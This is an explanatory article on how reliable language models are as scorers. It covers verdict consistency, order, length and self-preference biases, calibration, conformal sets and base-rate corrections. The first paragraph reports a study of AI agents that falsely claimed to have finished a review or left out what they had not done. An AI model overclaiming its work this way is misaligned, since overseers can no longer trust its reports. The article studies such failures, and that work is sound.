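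Newer models can score more consistently when the categories are clearly separated. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 reports by AI agents that had not finished a review, and judged whether the agent in each report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed to have finished. It gave the same verdict in all eight runs for 91% of the reports. Most of the splits were between leaving out the gap and making a false claim, a distinction over which a person might also hesitate.

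Pointwise scores also vary. In Yagubyan's tests, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale. If a scorer with similar variation gives the flood post a 7 for offensiveness and another post an 8, one run is not enough to conclude that the second post is more offensive.

One way to make verdicts more consistent is to ask several times and take the majority. With Yagubyan's models, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90% and eleven to 95%. Pairs whose verdicts often reversed needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Someone with a large batch could run every text once or twice, then run only the doubtful ones more times.

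Running a model several times can't correct a mistake it makes every time. Yang and colleagues measured how far a model's mistakes coincided between runs, on a scale where 1 means that its votes on each item are either all right or all wrong. The Qwen3 models scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark, so a second or third vote added almost nothing. The MiniMax models scored about 0.7.

### The order of the texts

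*Position bias* is a tendency to prefer a text because it came first or second. Norman and colleagues measured it on MT-Bench as the distance between the first position's share of wins and one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none, at 0.002. Qwen 3 8B (0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) had the most, even though they repeat their verdicts almost perfectly (see the first section). Qwen's test-retest reliability was 0.992, the highest of any model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.988.

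A low average position bias can be misleading because opposite biases can cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict on 18% of the MT-Bench pairs, apparently because it favoured the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Some of these changes were probably run-to-run noise, since its test-retest reliability was among the lowest.

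Order matters more when the texts are hard to tell apart. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had models compare pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. In tests by Norman and colleagues, swapping the order changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 4% and 2%, so the problem is now small for at least some of the strongest models.

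The standard remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, count a win only when the verdicts match, and otherwise call the pair a tie. This doubles the number of model calls, and with a model like GPT-4o-mini it would leave more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs undecided. Not much is lost by calling those pairs ties, because when the verdict changes with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so the verdicts on those pairs are no more accurate than guessing.

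But a verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped can still be wrong. The models that Shaik and colleagues tested chose the correct answer in only 60–69% of the JudgeBench pairs where order made no difference.

Adding examples to the prompt can also make verdicts depend less on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by including three sample judgements, which made each call four times as expensive. They warned that the more consistent verdicts were not necessarily more accurate. Pointwise scoring avoids order effects because the model scores each answer separately.

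### Length and layout

Some early scorers often rated answers higher just for being longer. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the longer version better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Length bias has shrunk a great deal, but it is too early to ignore it. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost none, with a correlation between the difference in length and the verdict below 0.011 for each of their 21 models. They caution that this holds for one set of instructions and one way of measuring the bias. They also used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so their measure can't isolate the effect of extra words on a given answer. When Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless padding,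 they still measured a bias of about 0.13 for the MiniMax models and 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3.

One correction adjusts statistically for length after the scoring. It changes a chatbot's overall win rate but, as Ayyagari points out, leaves each individual verdict unchanged. It can therefore make a ranking of chatbots fairer, but it would not help a person whose post was removed.

Layout can also affect scores. Dev and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, built the Judge Reliability Harness, a tool that alters the text being scored and checks whether the score changes. In one test, four models graded school essays from 1 to 6. After changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation, the grade matched the expected one only 35–53% of the time, compared with 60% after a paraphrase. Dev and colleagues conclude that scorers are more sensitive to formatting than to rewording.

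That conclusion needs some caution, because even unchanged copies of the essays got the expected grade only 37.5% of the time. Much of the apparent effect of layout could be ordinary variation in the grades. Layout does seem to have had some effect, since grades were off by an average of 1.3 points after one kind of layout change, compared with 0.8 for the unchanged copies. Neither figure is precise, because each test used only ten essays. On a different benchmark, about national security, the models were more robust to changes of layout than to paraphrases.

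Scorers respond to features like these in fairly regular ways, so people can write texts to get high scores rather than to meet the criterion.

### The wording of the instructions

Rewording the instructions can change a model's verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan wrote two sets of instructions with the same meaning and tested both on ten pairs of answers with each of two models. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 runs, and some of the pairs were close, so chance may have caused some of the changes.

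Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a method from educational testing to separate the scorer's quirks from the quality of the text. Examiners use *item response theory* to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the text takes the student's place. The probability that it gets a score of at least k is

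P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k))).

θ is the underlying quality of the text, and β_k is the quality at which the scorer becomes more likely than not to give k or higher. α is how sharply the scorer separates texts on either side of that point. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a threshold in place of the second text. Choi and colleagues gave each scorer three trivially different prompts, which contained a typo, an extra line break or a paraphrase. They let α and β vary with the prompt but kept θ the same, since a typo in the instructions can't change the quality of the text.

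They then set two requirements. Variation between the prompts, measured as a standard deviation divided by a mean, had to stay below 0.10. At least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to come from real differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They present results for seven models on three text-scoring tasks, and only two of the 21 combinations met both requirements. These were GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, both judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but some combinations missed them by a lot. GPT-4o-mini's variation between prompts on that same task was 0.92.

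On a set of conversations, a more detailed rubric helped all seven models and lowered the average variation between prompts from 0.22 to 0.16. Having the models reason before giving a verdict helped five of them but doubled the variation for GPT-4o-mini. Switching to a 5-point scale raised the share of real differences from 71% to 93% and hardly changed how sensitive the scores were to wording. These improvements in reliability don't show that the scores became more valid.

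Another check compared the scorers' estimates with those based on human ratings. When rating how engaging a chatbot's replies were, the models spread their scores two to three times as widely as people did. A user can fix the spread by rescaling the scores, but this won't correct any errors in how the replies are ranked.

### A model's own writing

Chatbot developers often use one model to rate the answers of several, including its own. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered the evidence too thin to establish whether models favour their own answers. According to Ayyagari, a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that models recognise and prefer their own outputs.

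The difficulty is that a model which writes good answers *should* give them high scores. Researchers have tried several ways of separating this from bias:

- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a model gives its own answer and subtracts a trusted reference score for the same answer, so a good answer no longer counts as evidence of bias.
- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at questions the model answered badly. It compares how often the model prefers its own bad answer with how often it prefers a similarly bad answer from another model. A model that can't solve a problem may misjudge everyone's answers to it, and this comparison allows for that.
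- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical questions, keeps the answer fixed and compares the rank it gets from the model that wrote it with the ranks it gets from other models.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that models' apparent preference for their own texts disappeared under controlled conditions. In the uncorrected averages, Kimi K2.6 rated its own texts 1.09 points higher than other models' texts, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. A raw gap is therefore weak evidence of bias, and the early figures from 2023 may partly reflect good writing rather than bias.

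The simplest precaution against self-preference is to use a scorer from a different developer. Self-preference would matter for the flood post only if a chatbot had written or polished it. A human writer's identity can also affect scores, for example through dialect, and this matters much more when judging offensiveness.

### Finding the bias inside the model

All of these tests change the input and observe the output, while Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, examine what happens inside the model between the two. They took answers to 4,500 questions and changed their presentation but not their factual content. Some versions started with "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:". Others ended with a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, or that its author was an extremist. These cues changed the scores, and the unfavourable ones generally had the larger effect.

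As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states for the plain and altered answers in three mid-sized open models. For each type of cue, the differences lay mostly along a few directions, meaning that certain combinations of numbers rose or fell together. Adding one of these directions to the hidden state while the model read a plain answer reproduced the biased scoring, and subtracting it while the model read an altered answer restored the original scores. Random changes of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect.

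This is good evidence that the directions influence the score, although other processes in the model may influence it too. A predictor that used the hidden states could also tell which altered answers would lose points, with an *AUC* of 0.82 on three benchmarks that were not used to build it. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that would lose points gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen answer that would not, so guessing would give 0.5. A predictor that saw only the text reached about 0.63. Shaik and colleagues used a similar method to predict which verdicts would change if the order of the answers were reversed, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.85. This might eventually save people from running every comparison twice, but they have not yet tested that.

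Both techniques need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't provide for their closed models. Correcting a bias this way also requires deciding that the cue should not affect the score. That is easy to accept for the "GPT-2:" label, but less obvious for the reviewers' opinions, which would be reasonable evidence of quality if they were real.

### Pooling several scorers

Models tend to be wrong about the same texts, so a majority vote among them removes fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent. Five scorers with independent errors, each right 70% of the time, would produce a correct majority 84% of the time.

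*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures the cost of this. For a panel of k scorers whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes it is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of votes can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 2.6, however many models there are.

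Other studies have also found that panels of models improve accuracy less than expected. Yang and colleagues combined models from different developers, but accuracy was still lower than it would have been if the models had made independent errors. Dev and colleagues tested scorers on records of AI agents' behaviour. Their best panel of three was right 90.6% of the time, but GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each did equally well alone.

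Pooling is more likely to help with errors that the models don't share. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and recorded which verdicts changed for each of four models. For any two models, less than a fifth of the items that changed for either one changed for both. A panel's verdict changes only when enough of its members change together, so a vote should remove many of these reversals, though the paper suggests this as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

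Using a second model can also reveal which conclusions depend on the choice of scorer. Ayyagari listed 15 expectations about which of two chatbots was better, based on evidence such as how their developers market them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer, 12 held on all ten runs, but only 8 held with every model that judged them. Repeated runs of Gemini alone would not have shown that the other four depended on the scorer.

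Disagreement within a panel is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring than it seems. The nine models were all right on 290 items and all wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item. If they all gave the same wrong label on each of the 51 items, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were mistaken.

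## Does the model know when its score is likely to be wrong?

A moderator who can't check every verdict would like to know which ones to check. Agreement among models is one imperfect guide. Another is the confidence a scorer can attach to each verdict, such as "offensive, 90% sure". *Calibration* is how closely this confidence matches how often the scorer is right. If a scorer is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence will be correct.

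The most common measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. You sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a scorer gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, and each bin holds half the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.10.

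Confidence can have a low ECE and still not be useful. This scorer is right 65% of the time overall, so if it gave every verdict a confidence of 65%, its ECE would be zero, but the moderator couldn't tell which verdicts to check. AUC measures how well the confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. Here it is the probability that a correct verdict has a higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The scorer in the example gets 0.245. It would get 0.228 by giving every verdict 65%, and 0.225 by giving 70% to the half of its verdicts that are right 70% of the time and 60% to the half that are right 60% of the time.

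### Why 8 out of 10 is not 80%

A score of 8 out of 10 for offensiveness is a rating of how offensive the post is, not a probability, and a model can be just as sure of a 1 as of an 8. Even when the model answers a yes-or-no question with "0.8", the number means little until someone compares the model's scores with outcomes. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that calibration is a property of a scorer on a particular set of texts, not of the scorer alone.

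The town board could turn a score of 8 into a probability by collecting posts that scored 8 and counting how many its moderators removed. If they removed 55 out of 100, an 8 means a 55% chance of removal on that board. For the parish newsletter, the same score might mean a 95% chance.

### Three sources of confidence

The simplest source is what the model says when the prompt asks how sure it is. The second is the probability of the token that contains its answer, and the third is how often repeated runs agree. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the ECE of each on JudgeBench. These are some of their results:

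| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.18 | not measured | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Most of the models were badly overconfident, but some of the measured overconfidence may come from how the study graded verdicts. Mistral Nemo was right only about 20% of the time, while random guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so the study probably used a stricter rule than checking a single choice. Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than agreement between runs for 9 of the 14 models.

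Stated confidence also looks much worse on AUC than on ECE. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open models on three sets of paired answers. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its AUC was between 0.45 and 0.50 in all of them, so it was no help in finding the mistakes. Token probability had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.80. Averaging the probabilities over both orders of the answers raised the AUC in every combination, though sometimes only slightly.

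Newer models may be better at stating their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.188, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of the newest. Because the questions had correct answers, the results are more relevant to scoring text for accuracy than for offensiveness.

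Token probabilities are often unavailable or uninformative. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that they are unavailable for Claude models, and for OpenAI's reasoning models while reasoning is on. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote its analysis and verdict in a structured format, at least 99.4% of the probabilities were above 0.999, probably because the analysis had already settled the answer before the model wrote the verdict. On three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones, with AUCs from 0.32 to 0.49.

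Qi and colleagues at the job-search company Indeed estimate confidence from the model's written analysis instead. Their method checks what share of the reasoning steps support the verdict, how evenly the individual claims are split, and whether passages the model quotes really appear in the source. On three public datasets, the method had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini. On three of Indeed's own factual checks with GPT-5.4-mini, sending 18–23% of the verdicts to a person would have caught 71–88% of the mistakes. But the method did no better than chance at detecting mistakes in judging whether a text promised too much, where the model has less evidence to quote. It would probably work better for the claim about the flood money than for the word "Crook".

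Agreement between repeated runs can be measured for any model, but a model can repeat the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult exam questions, with 50 runs per question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave consistent answers less often and was slightly more accurate. Exam questions differ from scoring tasks, so the error rate for scorers could be quite different.

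*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a fourth source of confidence estimates, which requires access to the model's hidden states (its internal numbers). A small predictor that uses these states was better calibrated than either stated confidence or repeated runs, and needed about a tenth of the computing power.

### Correcting the confidence with labelled examples

If a scorer is overconfident in a regular way, a small labelled sample can correct it. *Temperature scaling* changes the odds by a single number, T:

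new odds = (old odds)^(1/T).

With T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). In the example with 200 verdicts, a T of about 2.6 lowers 90% to the correct 70%, but it also lowers the other confidence, which was already correct at 60%, to 54%. *Platt scaling* has two adjustable numbers, so it can fit both confidences. Here the new odds are about 1.36 × (old odds)^0.25, which turns 90% into 70% and leaves 60% unchanged.

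Neither correction normally changes how the verdicts rank by confidence, so neither helps find the least reliable ones. The corrections matter when someone reads a confidence score as a probability or compares it with a fixed cut-off.

A correction that works for one kind of text can make things worse for another. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections on one of eight tasks, such as maths problems or summaries, and applied them to the others, using eight small models. Platt scaling fitted on another task gave a worse Brier score than no correction in 34% of cases. Fitting it on 16 labelled examples from the new task reduced this to 12%. Temperature scaling gave a worse score in 13% of cases when fitted on another task and 9% when fitted on the new one, so using this simpler method accounted for much of the improvement. Each test had only 24 texts, so individual results are noisy, but the averages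 suggest that a board with few labels should choose temperature scaling and label some of its own posts.

Unlabelled posts are not enough to show how often a scorer is right, however many there are. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two cases in which the texts and the scorer's outputs are the same, but the scorer is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method that doesn't use labels has to give the same confidence in both cases, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

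### Right on average, wrong for a group

Suppose a scorer assigns 80% confidence to each of its judgments on 200 posts and is right about 160 of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But it may have been right about 95 of the 100 posts on football and only 65 of the 100 on the council. A correction based only on confidence can't fix this, because it adjusts every 80% score by the same amount. For people who write about the council, the scorer would be much less reliable than its average suggests.

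*Multicalibration* requires a scorer's confidence to be right within many groups at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to the familiar biases of scorers, treating them as calibration errors within groups. If a scorer favours long answers, for example, its confidence will be wrong in pairs where one answer is much longer than the other. In the main experiments, the scorer was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, and it stated how confident it was that people would prefer the first answer. A second program received this confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differed. It used comparisons labelled by people to learn where the confidence was too high or too low, and corrected it there.

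CallM works without a list of biases. Across five datasets, it reduced the worst calibration error among the groups by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for favouring the scorer's own model family. The other methods achieved reductions of at most 36%, 22% and 31%. They were at a disadvantage because they mostly don't learn from labelled comparisons, but CallM also beat ordinary calibration methods that used the same labels. Specifying which groups to protect reduced the errors further, by about a third on average for length. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

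The error for position was much lower with more labelled data. It was 2.8% on a dataset with 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one with 709, and a town board is more likely to have a dataset of the smaller size. The paper also states that its guarantees are weaker for rare groups and don't cover a bias that the numerical summary misses. It tested only pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the method works for scores for individual texts, which moderators usually need. The labels come from people's preferences, so the corrected scorer inherits any prejudice in them.

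### Circular preferences

Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) are one warning sign that can be detected without labels. If the texts have a true order, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such circles in four models' comparisons of eight summaries for each of 30 news articles. Depending on the model and the criterion, between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one circle.

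Eight summaries make 56 groups of three, so even a low rate of circular groups can leave most articles with at least one. If each group had an independent 2% chance of being circular, 68% of the articles would have at least one circle. Only 0.8–4.1% of the groups were circular, compared with 25% for a scorer that guesses. The circles were concentrated in a few articles, though. In the worst one, 30% of the groups were circular, which is a good reason to have a person read those summaries. The absence of circles is less informative, since a scorer that always prefers the longest text will never produce one.

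### A range of scores with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single score with a set of scores that contains the human score at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the version Gupta and Kumar use, the first step is to measure the gap between the model's score and the human score on posts that people have already scored. With 99 posts and a target of 90%, the gap to use is the 90th smallest. If that gap is 1 and the model gives the flood post a 4, the set is 3, 4 and 5.

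If the flood post is the same kind of post as the other 99, its gap is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest gap. This guarantee holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model gets larger sets.

Gupta and Kumar's sets met the guarantee for all four models and four criteria, but many were nearly useless because they included most of the possible scores. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average set contained about 3.0 scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence and 4.9 for fluency and consistency. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the models can't reliably judge fluency or consistency. But *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection of summaries and one of the same models, and reports the opposite order. With one of its methods, GPT-4o mini's ranges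 were 1.15 points wide for consistency, 1.44 for fluency and 2.87 for coherence.

The difference probably comes from the method. Sheng and colleagues first learn how the human scores relate to the model's token probabilities, so their method can correct for a model that is consistently too harsh. Gupta and Kumar's method counts that harshness as uncertainty. It also allows the same gap around the model's score for every text, so the size of a set depends only on how close that score is to an end of the scale. Gupta and Kumar recommend sending texts with large sets to a person, but within a single criterion, set size was only weakly related to the model's error, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.34.

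Badshah and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for comparisons, in which the scorer declines to answer when its confidence is below a cut-off. They use labelled pairs to choose a cut-off that keeps errors among the accepted verdicts below 10%. Each correct verdict above the cut-off adds 0.1 to a total, each mistake subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. With one mistake, at least 19 correct verdicts are therefore needed. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B answered 54% of the pairs under this rule, with an error rate of 9.8%. Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 25%.

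All these guarantees are averages, so a 90% rate over all posts could be 98% for posts about football and 60% for those about the council. They also require the labelled and new texts to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. If the texts aren't exchangeable, the guarantee can fail badly. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), sets of possible diagnoses built to contain the right one 90% of the time did so for 80–98% of patients in the original dataset, but for only 21–25% in a different group.

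For the town board, the guarantee could stop holding if a flood brought in a new kind of post, if people started rewording posts to get past the scorer, or if the model's provider updated it. The sets might look much the same even then, so the board would have to keep labelling new posts to check whether the guarantee still held.

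## What can be concluded from a scorer with known error rates?

For a yes-or-no criterion, testing the scorer on labelled texts gives two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of texts with the property that the scorer flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of texts without the property that it flags. The probability that a flagged text has the property also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all texts that have the property.

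Suppose a platform runs a scorer over a million posts to find threats of violence, and 1,000 of the posts contain one, a base rate of 0.1%. The scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The platform may want to know whether a particular flagged post is a threat, or how many threats there are in total.

### Is this flagged post a threat?

The scorer flags 900 of the 1,000 threats. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless posts, which is 9,990. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that have the property:

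900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%.

About eleven out of every twelve flagged posts are harmless, even though the scorer is right about 99% of all posts.

The same scorer would have a precision of 91% if a tenth of the posts were threats, and 99% on a test set with equal numbers of threats and harmless posts. A developer who quotes the 99% figure is right about the test set, but that figure has little to do with the platform. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) repeats an extreme example about searching the web for text in rare languages. A program with 99% precision on balanced data might find 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in some language. But with a false-positive rate of 0.01% over 100 billion documents, it would also collect 10 million documents in other languages.

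Lowering the false-positive rate improves precision far more than raising the sensitivity does. If the threat scorer caught every threat, its precision would rise only to 9.1%. If its false-positive rate fell to 0.01%, it would flag about 100 harmless posts and its precision would be 90%. In theory, a platform could reach that false-positive rate by requiring two scorers to agree. If each had a 1% false-positive rate and their mistakes were independent, they would both flag only 0.01% of harmless posts, though they would also both catch only 81% of the threats. But models tend to make mistakes on the same texts, so the real improvement would be smaller.

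A flag with 8.3% precision is still useful for deciding what to read. It raises the probability that a post is a threat from 0.1% to 8.3%, and a person can check 10,890 posts much more easily than a million. That person will make mistakes too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a well-documented tendency for people to miss more positives when positives are rare. In a field experiment on a medical crowdsourcing platform, labellers missed fewer positives when they got feedback on a more balanced set of examples. The experiment used medical images rather than threats, but a moderator who finds only about one threat in every twelve flagged posts may well miss some for the same reason.

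### Where to set the threshold

Many scorers give a number, and someone has to choose the *threshold* above which a post counts as flagged. Raising it reduces false positives but misses more of the real cases. With invented error rates for three thresholds, the million posts might come out like this:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Threats missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
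|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 30 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 86% |

None of these is the correct threshold in general. Suppose the scorer gives a well-calibrated probability, p, that a post is a threat. Let F be the harm done by flagging a harmless post and M the harm done by missing a threat. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is therefore better when

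p > F / (F + M).

If missing a threat is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless post, the platform should flag any post with more than a 10% chance of being a threat. The threshold rises to 90% if flagging a harmless post is nine times as bad as missing a threat.

F depends on what happens after a flag. When a flag only puts the post in a moderator's queue, F is perhaps half a minute of the moderator's time. When it triggers automatic removal or a call to the police, F is much larger, so the same scorer needs a higher threshold. A false positive harms the author of a harmless post and a miss harms the target of a threat, but the platform chooses the threshold and may be little affected by either error. A censor who doesn't mind silencing harmless writers could treat F as almost zero. The average can also hide the fact that some groups of writers get many more false positives than others.

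### How many threats are there?

The scorer flags 1.089% of the posts, almost eleven times the true share of threats. It wrongly flags 9,990 posts and misses only 100, so its mistakes don't cancel out. When a property is rare, false positives cause nearly all of the error in the total.

Pinterest faces this problem in its daily estimates of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, in which a language model labels a sample of posts. They calculate that with a base rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes the measured rate 90% too high. They therefore tune their prompts to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping sensitivity above a set level. They don't trust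 a sudden rise until they have relabelled the same posts and experts have checked the most influential ones. Pinterest uses these labels only to measure totals, not to act against posts or their authors.

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can recover the true share. Call the true share θ. The flagged posts are the real cases that the scorer catches plus the harmless posts that it flags by mistake:

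flagged share = sensitivity × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ).

*Specificity* is one minus the false-positive rate. Solving for θ gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the million posts, this is

(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001,

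or 0.1%, which is exactly right.

The correction is fragile because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, 1.089% and 1%. If the platform assumes a false-positive rate of 1% but the real rate is 1.05%, the scorer flags 1.139% of the posts and the corrected estimate is 0.16%, which is more than 50% too high. If the real rate is 0.95%, the estimate falls to 0.04%, and at 0.9% it is negative.

People would have to label about 150,000 harmless posts to measure a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points. But if they labelled 150,000 posts chosen at random, they would find about 150 threats and could estimate the share of threats directly. That estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.016 percentage points, compared with 0.057 for the corrected scorer estimate, so the platform would do better to use the direct estimate for a property this rare.

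Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* when the Rogan-Gladen correction does better than human labels alone, assuming that machine scores are practically free. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to ever do better. If both are 90%, it does better only when the true share is between 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven models they tested was accurate enough to do better than human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

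Even when the correction doesn't save labels, it is much safer than reporting the raw scores. In a simulation with 1,000 texts, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the usual 95% interval around the raw share almost never contained the true share. Lee and colleagues' interval, which also allows for uncertainty in the error rates, contained it about 95% of the time. Their intervals are wider, however, and averaged 18 to 27 percentage points for chatbots' win rates on Chatbot Arena.

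Sometimes a scorer's false-positive rate can be measured without human labelling, using texts already known to lack the property. To estimate how many scientific preprints are written by AI, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) measures this rate on a large set of papers from 2020 to 2022. Nearly every flag on those papers must have been a mistake, because ChatGPT was not yet in wide use. The paper also assumes that its detectors catch every AI-written paper, so if they miss some, its estimates are too low.

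No correction can fix the results of a scorer that doesn't detect the property at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a scorer meant to catch failures by AI agents handling customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper points out that when such a scorer flags nothing, the formula has nothing to scale up. If the scorer had an independent one-in-five chance of catching each failure, a lack of flags would still be informative, since the scorer would miss all of 14 failures only about 4% of the time. But a scorer may regularly catch some kinds of failure and never catch others, and only human checks can reveal the kinds it never catches.

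### Combining machine scores with a human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human labels to measure the average error of the machine scores, then subtracts it. Suppose the town board wants the average offensiveness of 100,000 old posts on a scale from 1 to 10. The scorer's average is 4.1. Moderators give 200 randomly chosen posts an average of 3.7, and the scorer gives the same posts an average of 4.3. The scorer is 0.6 too high on these posts, so the estimate for the whole collection is 4.1 − 0.6 = 3.5.

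*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that this gives a valid interval without assuming anything about how good the model is. The interval is narrower than one from human labels alone when the gaps between machine and human scores vary less than the human scores themselves. If the moderators' scores have a standard deviation of 2, their 200 labels give a margin of error of 0.28. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate has a margin of 0.14, which human labels alone could match only with 800 posts. A scorer that is always exactly 3 points too high would add no error to the combined estimate, because the gap would never vary.

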